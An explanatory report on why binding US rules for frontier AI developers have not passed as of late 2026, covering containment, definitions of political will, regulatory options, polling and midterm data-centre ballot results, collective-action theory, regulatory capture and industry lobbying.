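# Political Will to Contain AI: Why Powerful Groups Resist Regulation and When They Give Way

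## What political will to contain AI means

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train general-purpose models, computer systems that write software, answer questions, do research and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, are mostly American and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models could speed up medical progress and economic growth. They could also help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, put many people out of work, or escape human control.

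Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want stricter rules for AI, and since September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers have also asked for binding rules. Yet as of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law that sets such rules. People often blame a lack of political will, but that phrase can refer to several different failures. "Containment", the word many writers use for the goal, can also mean several different things.

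### Containment

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now leads AI model development at Microsoft. He made containment the central idea of *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. An excerpt from the book, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution* (Suleyman, 2023), defines containment as the power to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. Containment includes technical safeguards, company culture and international agreements as well as law.

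Three incentives work against containing AI. Governments want the strongest technology for themselves and fear what a rival would do with a lead. Companies stand to earn immense sums. Researchers publish their results and build on one another's work, so nobody directs the field as a whole. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) gives most weight to the rivalry between states, because a government that wants to restrain AI also wants to own it: "Advantage and control point in opposing directions." He therefore thinks regulation is necessary but not enough. A national law can bind the companies within its reach, but it does not reduce the rivalry with other countries.

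He also lists properties that make a technology harder or easier to contain. A technology is harder to contain if it is cheap, has many uses, or gives whoever leads in it military or economic power. It is easier to contain if a substitute exists, as one did for CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. AI is hard to contain by nearly all of these measures. The main exception is hardware, because advanced chips depend on specialised machines and knowledge that few places have. This gives governments something physical to control, at least in the near term.

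Engineers use the same word for something much narrower, the confinement of a single AI system so that it cannot act outside the limits its developer has set. Suleyman (2025) also uses it this way in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, where he defines "contain" as "secure and control" and asks how anyone could do that to a system that keeps getting smarter. Either kind of containment can exist without the other. A company might confine every model it builds while the public has no legal means of stopping it from building the next one, and a government might have full power to close a laboratory whose engineers cannot control what they have made. Political will bears mainly on the wider sense, society's ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology, and the word has that sense from here on.

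Reviewers of the book agreed more with its account of the problem than with its remedies. In *AI's Wave*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) noted that Suleyman spends three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible, then offers ten steps towards it in a final chapter. They found many of those steps naive. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, for example, but making AI safe across many countries is not a well-defined engineering task like landing on the moon. In *The Coming Wave*, a review for a US military journal, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) called his account of the problem "spot on" but objected to his reliance on the nation-state. They argued that containment has to be international and that states would have to give up some power to achieve it.

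That second objection fits the book's emphasis better than Suleyman's position as a whole, since Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, asks for treaties, licensing and a mass public movement. In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, he concedes a more serious gap, that "there is no functional 'we' here", although people like to say that "we" can fix the problems our technology creates. Containment is an ability, and somebody with authority has to want to build it and then to use it.

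### Political will

Specialists in reform distrust the phrase "political will". The UK government's *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a note for international development workers, repeats Hammergren's 1998 complaint that the term is "never defined except by its absence". It also quotes Marquette, who says talk of missing will has become "like a resigned shrug". The explanation is circular because when a reform fails, observers conclude that the will was lacking, and the failure is their only evidence.

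Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, tried to get out of this circle by splitting the concept into parts that an observer can check before the outcome is known. On their definition political will exists when

- a sufficient set of decision makers
- shares an understanding of a particular problem on the formal agenda, and
- is committed to supporting
- a solution that all of them recognise and that could work.

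What counts as a "sufficient" set of decision makers depends on the country's institutions. The set must include every veto player, meaning every person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. One leader's private conviction does not amount to political will unless that leader is a dictator. Voters, companies and campaigners are constituencies, groups whose support or opposition a decision maker has reason to care about, rather than decision makers themselves. They mostly affect the third part, commitment.

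Suppose a bill would require frontier developers to let outside experts test each new model before release. Majorities in both houses of Congress fear the same dangers, sincerely support the bill and have competent testers available, but the president vetoes it and they cannot override him. The set of decision makers who support the bill is then too small. Something close to this may happen in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill but that the White House may be unreceptive.

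Now suppose the president would sign, and everybody sincerely favours testing, but half the supporters are worried about biological weapons and the other half about layoffs. A test for one doesn't measure the other, so the supporters will stop agreeing as soon as someone has to specify what to test for. The four parts are therefore not fully independent, because people who disagree about the problem will usually disagree about the solution too.

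Commitment is missing when enough politicians agree on the danger and the remedy and sponsor the bill, but abandon it once supporting it starts to hurt them. Until then, a promise that requires little sacrifice looks much like one that requires a lot. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence required little sacrifice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page pact on 29 September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and President Trump called it "morally binding". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as formalising self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. A company that abandons it breaks no law, and the government has promised very little.

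A workable solution can also be missing. Everyone whose support matters might sincerely want the testing bill, but nobody might know how to run the tests. The current situation is close to this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework and concluded that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. There is also no pool of certified assessors. Developing both would take years.

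Another reason Post and her colleagues are strict about solutions is that politicians sometimes pass laws they expect to fail, create an agency and give it no money, or study a question until attention moves on. None of this counts as political will under their definition. Their example of political will is the closing of surplus US military bases. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the country had too many, but each member fought to keep the one back home. So in the late 1980s Congress set up a commission to draw up a single list of bases to close, which the president and Congress could accept or reject only as a whole.

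They also applied the definition to the US health-care reform of 2009 and 2010, which shows how quickly political will can change. The reformers had the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate, then lost one in a special election in Massachusetts. Support wavered over months of debate as private insurers campaigned against the plan, and the White House gave up the government-run insurance option that insurers disliked most. A milder version of the law eventually passed through a special budget procedure. Political will can therefore be strong enough to pass a law but too weak to pass the version its supporters first wanted.

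Commitment is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to observe, as Post and colleagues admit. Observers have to infer it from indirect signs, such as the resources politicians assign to an issue, the promises that would hurt them politically to break, and the people they answer to. The definition also helps identify which part of political will is missing, but doesn't explain why. The British note recommends looking for a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all of them end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. Such a problem could explain a lack of commitment, so it complements the four-part definition.

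### The range of possible rules

Political will is always will to adopt a particular solution, and "regulating AI" can mean at least six, ranging roughly from mild to strict. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out a similar progression, from transparency to government power to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further.

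1. Disclosure. Developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this type. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.
2. Risk assessment. Developers must investigate what harm a model could do, and not merely publish whatever they happen to know. This comes first among the five principles for legislation that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put forward on 30 November.
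3. Outside testing. Somebody other than the developer checks the model. Amodei's principles include audits and also embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's.
4. Power to block a release. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, Amodei wanted this power for models that mandatory outside tests show to "present unacceptable risks". In June 2026 that went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.
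5. Limits on pace. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that the prevention of risks needs time to catch up. One version is a compulsory wait before a new model may help build its successor.
6. A halt. Developers stop training more capable models altogether, for a time or indefinitely. Amodei calls this "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

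The details matter even within one step. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Michael Parekh, 2026) points out that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic's self-imposed wait lasts 14. A developer could accept the shorter wait and oppose the longer one. The same step can also be voluntary or compulsory. The White House accord already includes outside evaluation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as sufficient, while Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

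So a person's position on regulation is hard to state in one word. The American Enterprise Institute supports the first step, and Amodei supports five and rejects the sixth. Critics of a bill may also support regulation, and some of the fiercest criticism of Anthropic's draft legislation came from people who want strict rules. When the draft leaked in October 2026, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

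Agreement also seems to weaken as proposals become more specific. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed a slowdown in September, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. A day after Amodei's five principles appeared, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. One day is too short to judge a proposal's prospects, but the contrast is what one would expect if people had agreed on a direction but not yet on a solution.

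### The main constituencies

Elected politicians answer to more than voters. Post and colleagues count businesses, campaign funders and foreign powers among the constituencies that can sway a decision maker, and some bodies, such as Congress, are both decision makers and constituencies. Few of these groups are united. Among frontier developers, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, subtly disagreed with the September calls for a slowdown, according to Holmes in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*. Investors do not always punish restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

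Governments outside the United States differ in how much they can do alone. The writer Sebastian Mallaby argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

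The table gives the main stakes in binding US rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Constituency | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|
| Public | Protection from accidents and misuse; perhaps a longer wait for new medicines and other benefits |
| Frontier developers | Time for safety work, and the same duties for rivals; less freedom over when to train and release models |
| Investors and chip makers | Slower growth in sales and profits, against a lower risk of a disaster that damages the whole industry |
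| Smaller firms | Little change if rules cover only the largest models; a lasting handicap if compliance costs fall on everyone |
| White House | Credit for preventing harm; less room to press ahead with the AI dominance that Trump sees as part of his legacy |
| Congress | Credit with worried voters; conflict with the president and with companies that oppose the rules |
| States | A national standard behind their own efforts, or the loss of their laws if a federal law overrides them |
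| Defence agencies | Earlier warning of dangerous capabilities; possibly slower access to the strongest models |
| Other governments | Some protection from American models they cannot control; for China, a chance to catch up if only the US slows |

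## How public concern becomes political pressure, or does not

Public opinion puts pressure on a legislator only if people hold the opinion, think it matters, connect it with a party or candidate and act on it when they vote, and the legislator then notices. Most Americans already think AI needs stricter rules, but that opinion loses force at the later steps. Polls from the autumn of 2026 and the midterm elections that November give a rough idea of where.

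### What people say they want

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

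Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to step in. Two October polls asked about regulation directly. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reports in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. Even most people who said they love AI wanted more regulation. The University of Southern California asked 2,980 people whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 76% said yes, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day (Millman, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

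Opinion in Britain looks similar. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025), a survey of about 3,500 UK residents in late 2024, found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it. That is milder than demanding new laws, and the survey is two years older than the American ones, so the percentages are not comparable.

### What the questions leave out

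Poll respondents can ask for more regulation without giving anything up. AP-NORC pollsters asked people to rate several goals for AI policy, one at a time. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A person can rate all four goals as very important, and many evidently did, so a senator can't tell from the answers which goal those people would sacrifice when two of them conflict.

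A harder question would ask whether people would accept a year's delay in new medical treatments so that outsiders can test each model before release, and whether they would accept it if Chinese companies caught up in the meantime. Support would probably fall, though we can't tell from these polls how far. The delay would matter to many respondents, since half of Navigator's sample picked health and science as one of the two things about AI that make them most hopeful.

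Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" may have attracted some of that support. When Navigator asked people to pick from a list the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 33% chose a new federal agency, while 48% chose independent experts and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The two questions measure different things, but a politician who saw only the 74% would overestimate enthusiasm for a new agency.

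"More regulation" could also mean anything from disclosure rules to a halt, so politicians with very different bills could all claim to speak for Navigator's 66%.

Support can shrink further once opponents start to campaign. In 2016, national polls put support for background checks on private gun sales above 80%, yet Maine voters rejected a measure requiring them, by about 52% to 48%. AI regulation can lose some support and still have more supporters than opponents, because few people want less of it. But the majority that favors it has not yet faced a national opposition campaign focused on a specific bill and its costs.

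### How much it matters to them

Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they judge politicians, not what they think about it. Estimates of the share of voters for whom AI is salient in the midterms range from almost none to more than half.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) covers a webinar in which Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, discussed the firm's post-election poll. He said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% of voters named data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*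 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

| What the pollster asked about | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI as what drove their vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% |
| AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country (NBC News, October) | 3% |
| AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research, October) | 21% |
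| AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their vote (NBC News exit poll) | 56% |

Most of the spread probably comes from question format. A voter can call data centres a major factor, say the same about grocery prices, health care and President Trump, and then pick prices when asked for only one issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

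Questions that make respondents choose are more useful to a legislator, because voters also have to choose. A voter who likes a candidate on prices but dislikes them on AI has to decide which issue matters more, and in 2026 that was seldom AI. The 56% figure is also weaker evidence about frontier developers because it combines AI with data centres, and the main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills.

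AI's salience is rising fast. In December 2025 only 7% of Navigator's respondents put it among their top five issues. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, level with crime and taxes. The cost of living was at 61%, jobs at 44% and health care at 41%. Since the share tripled in ten months, AI could be a much bigger issue by the next election, particularly if a disaster draws attention to it, but in November it was still secondary.

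### No obvious party to vote for

Even people who care a great deal about AI need someone to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. 67% disapproved of how Trump handles AI, but that had not given the Democrats much of a lead.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties were far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but close together on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. A candidate's party could therefore help a voter who wanted fewer data centres, but a voter who wanted outside testing of frontier models had to look up the candidate's individual record, which few voters do.

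Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. We can't tell from this whether their views on AI hurt them, because Republicans did very badly that night for many reasons and we don't know how many boosters held similar seats and won.

The evidence from advertising is mixed as well. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that both parties spent millions on ads attacking data centres. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centres by then, so the issue no longer set a Democrat apart. That is plausible, but candidates may also have chosen the message because they were in difficult races. A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate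 group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, though the group has an interest in that result.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed data centres voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed having one built in their area, but they mostly voted Republican anyway, so a Republican member of Congress could safely ignore their opposition.

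Voters also disagree about what worries them. Asked for their top two concerns, 44% of Navigator's respondents chose safety and security, which covered everything from scams to threats to humanity. The economy and the effect on society drew 35% each. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing faster than they could control. Asked how politicians should answer workers' fears, he said he didn't think there was a robust set of answers yet. Legislators who hear such general anger can't tell from it which bill would please their constituents.

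Public concern may not reach some legislators at all. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional aides to estimate what their constituents thought about five issues, including gun control and climate policy. The aides were often badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were further off. The study predates the fight over AI, but aides who have to learn a technical subject quickly have good reason to rely on the companies that know it.

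### Does policy follow opinion anyway?

Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about how much ordinary people's opinions affect American policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile. They also scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

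Gilens and Page then used a single statistical model to estimate how much each group's support raises the chance of a policy being adopted when the other groups' positions stay the same. Support from affluent people and from interest groups raised it considerably, while support from middle-income people made almost no difference. In a later reply to their critics, part of which appears on the Election Law Blog, they wrote that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

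Critics pointed out that the two income groups seldom disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined the same questions and found majorities of both groups on the same side about 90% of the time. On the 185 proposals where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, an advantage too small to call oligarchy.

Enns showed in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy can suit the middle class even when its level of support for a bill differs from that of the affluent. Suppose 70% of middle-income people and 55% of the affluent support one bill, while 40% and 25% support another. The groups are 15 points apart on each bill, but both prefer the first. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore pass the same bill first as one that listened only to the middle class.

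Another objection is statistical, because the separate influence of two groups on policy is hard to estimate when their opinions rise and fall together. Bashir (2015) ran the model on simulated data in which he had set each group's true influence, and found that the model could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

Gilens and Page fairly reply that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too are lucky rather than powerful. That kind of luck may be enough for AI regulation, however. USC found majorities for stricter rules in both parties, every region and every generation, so affluent Americans are probably not solidly opposed, though USC's published figures don't settle this. Critics of the 2014 study mostly didn't challenge its more worrying findings. Interest groups had their own influence on policy, and business groups had more than mass-membership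 groups. The status quo also had a large advantage. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it less than half the time.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, using newspaper coverage to measure how much attention each one received. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public paid little attention. Politicians gain little by mastering a subject that voters ignore, so it makes sense for them to defer to the managers, who know it well. When an issue becomes prominent, as executive pay did, politicians have a reason to study it and to be seen acting, and managers lose much of their advantage.

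AI is no longer a quiet subject in Culpepper's sense, but public attention doesn't extend to the details that determine what a law does. Voters know about data centres and job losses, yet hardly any know who would certify the auditors of a frontier model, or whether a compulsory wait between models should last 14 days or 90. A Congress under pressure to "do something about AI" could therefore pass a popular bill whose important clauses were written with almost no public scrutiny.

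### The data centre votes

The fight over data centres shows what happens when opinion doesn't have to pass through all those steps. On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted the results for Ballotpedia, an organisation that tracks American elections:

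- Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. Five were complete bans, 12 were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums.
- Voters defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio.
- The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects, data centres included.

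The 40-to-1 result overstates how united the country is, because data centres get onto local ballots where people are already fighting about them. Nine of the 41 measures were also non-binding, and 21 were in Ohio. But broader polls point the same way. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and that 71% of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. Unlike the majority for gun background checks in Maine, this majority held when people voted on ballot measures.

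People oppose data centres because they worry about their electricity bills, their water supply and the noise, and they can see the site from the road. They can also act on those worries, because a town can refuse permission. Since voters decide the question themselves, it doesn't matter which party they trust or whether they care more about the cost of living. Someone who ranks data centres twentieth among the country's problems can still vote no without giving up anything on the nineteen they rank higher.

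In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners for backing the project. More senior politicians had already noticed the opposition. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told his environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits, then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a moratorium. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

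### Will the anger reach frontier models?

There is reason to expect some of the opposition to data centres to become pressure to regulate AI. In the USC survey, 76% of people said the government does too little about AI and 78% said the same about data centres. The survey also found that 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when building data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek's webinar that wider worries about AI influence how people see the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Such complaints are about the industry as much as about local effects such as water use. Persily also saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes, so a national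 politician could take up the cause without alienating either side's voters.

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the data centre revolt the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" in American politics. He may be right about the anger, but voters have no national ballot measure through which to express it. A federal law for frontier developers has to go through Congress, where AI competes with every other issue, and the law's benefit, a lower chance of a catastrophe, is invisible when it works.

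Local complaints about data centres can also be resolved locally. In Perry, Ohio, voters approved a measure that requires developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. Cheaper electricity or a site further from town might satisfy many other opponents. Such measures would ease the pressure on politicians without making AI models any safer.

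The limits on building data centres could still slow AI down by accident. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity, and frontier developers need enormous computing power. But a shortage of computers slows careful and careless developers alike, and a company can look for another state or country. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, none of which would have to restrict what AI models can do.

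## How companies shape rules through lobbying and expertise

People who live near a planned data centre stand to lose a lot from it, so they turn up and vote. A federal law for frontier AI developers would instead put most of its costs on a handful of companies, while its main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would be spread thinly across everyone. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups usually organise better than large ones, even when the large group has more at stake in total.

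### A few firms against millions of people

Suppose a law requires five firms to pay for outside testing of their models. It costs each firm $400 million, or $2 billion in all. It also slightly reduces fraud and cyberattacks, which is worth $20 to each of 260 million adults, or $5.2 billion in all. The law is worth having because the public gains $3.2 billion more than the firms lose. But each firm loses 20 million times as much as each adult gains, so it has far more reason to fight the law than any one adult has to support it.

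Suppose either side can run a $10 million campaign that shifts the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points. For one firm, a ten-point better chance of avoiding a $400 million cost is worth $40 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. The public's campaign would be worth far more, $520 million to all adults together, and would cost each of them about four cents. But each adult would gain only $2, and would get it even if only other people paid. One person's four cents won't decide the outcome, and finding out what the bill does would take an evening, so most people reasonably do nothing.

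Olson thought that when large groups do organise, they manage it mainly by offering members something outsiders can't get, such as a union's legal help or a professional association's journal. He gave less weight to conviction and rich sponsors, but both matter in campaigns for AI safety. People who fear a catastrophe aren't motivated by a small financial gain, and philanthropists fund many of the campaign groups. Olson's argument predicts a lopsided contest, but the larger group can still win.

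In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified rules by whether few or many people benefit and whether few or many bear the burden. AI rules fall into all four resulting categories.

| Who gains and who pays | Wilson's name for it | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many gain, few pay | Entrepreneurial politics | Compulsory outside testing of frontier models |
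| Few gain, many pay | Client politics | Tax breaks for data centres |
| Few gain, few pay | Interest-group politics | Licence fees for the books and images used in training |
| Many gain, many pay | Majoritarian politics | A tax-funded laboratory that tests AI products |

Most of the rules that would contain frontier AI belong in the top row. Wilson called the politics in that row entrepreneurial because such a law usually needs a skilled campaigner or politician who can get the public to care about a small or distant benefit. Other AI disputes set organised interests against each other. Limits on chip exports reduce Nvidia's sales but protect American developers from Chinese competitors. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would give companies one set of rules but take power from governors and state legislators, who know how to resist it.

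### Capture and its limits

Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry at the public's expense. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler's classic account, argues that, as a rule, industries acquire their regulation and it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". In his theory, firms offer politicians votes and money in exchange for subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors. Stigler tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and states tended to set lower ones where railways carried freight over short distances, because trucks competed with them there.

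This kind of capture makes rules stricter for a company's rivals. Critics often accuse AI companies of seeking it, saying they ask for regulation to shut out smaller firms.

Stigler's theory overstates how often industries get their way. In 1976 Sam Peltzman showed that a politician who needs votes as well as money will seldom give an industry everything it wants. Industries also lose outright. In the mid-1960s American carmakers were far richer and better connected than Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had written a book about unsafe cars. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, the press found out, and the company's president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed a national car-safety law in September 1966. In 1978 Congress voted to end the controls on fares and routes that had protected the big airlines from competition. Most of them wanted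 to keep the controls, but economists, consumer groups and Senator Edward Kennedy had made the cost to passengers obvious.

People campaigning for frontier AI rules have a harder time with Wilson's entrepreneurial politics than Nader did, because he could point to crashed cars and they mostly have to warn about harms that haven't happened yet.

Later scholars widened the idea of capture to include rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned companies using rules to hold back competitors,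 and one of them, an economist, thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

Some opponents of regulation treat capture as a reason not to pass AI laws at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules that lawmakers write for them. He would instead rely on general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence, and let courts apply it to new cases. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups would also pressure a central regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might want it to protect them from AI.

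This is a good argument against a licensing system that incumbents help design, but a weaker one for having no AI law, since companies lobby for that too. Courts also mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is too late for the worst risks.

### Setting the agenda

Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10 and information management in nine. These counts reflect what well-placed people noticed in early 2024, before the recent growth in lobbying, and don't measure how much each kind of influence changed policy.

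Setting the agenda means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. It is an efficient way to oppose a law, because companies don't have to defeat a bill that is never proposed. The interviewees said that companies warn officials about an AI race with China and run workshops on which risks matter most. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

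Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of influence in six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme and compared industry witnesses' statements with senators'. Three ideas kept coming up in both groups: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because their success protects American values.

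In her best example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that caveat.

The evidence that senators got their other ideas from industry is weaker. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker both describing AI as a genie out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from him at the hearings. The largest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Senators and companies clearly shared a way of talking about AI, but we can't tell from the transcripts how much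 of it came from the companies.

### Direct lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter, and the latest filings cover July to September 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026). Those three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

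Most of the recent growth seems to come from companies newer to lobbying in Washington. Meta spent $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so its spending has barely changed. Anthropic, by contrast, spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in total for AI-related work in 2025.

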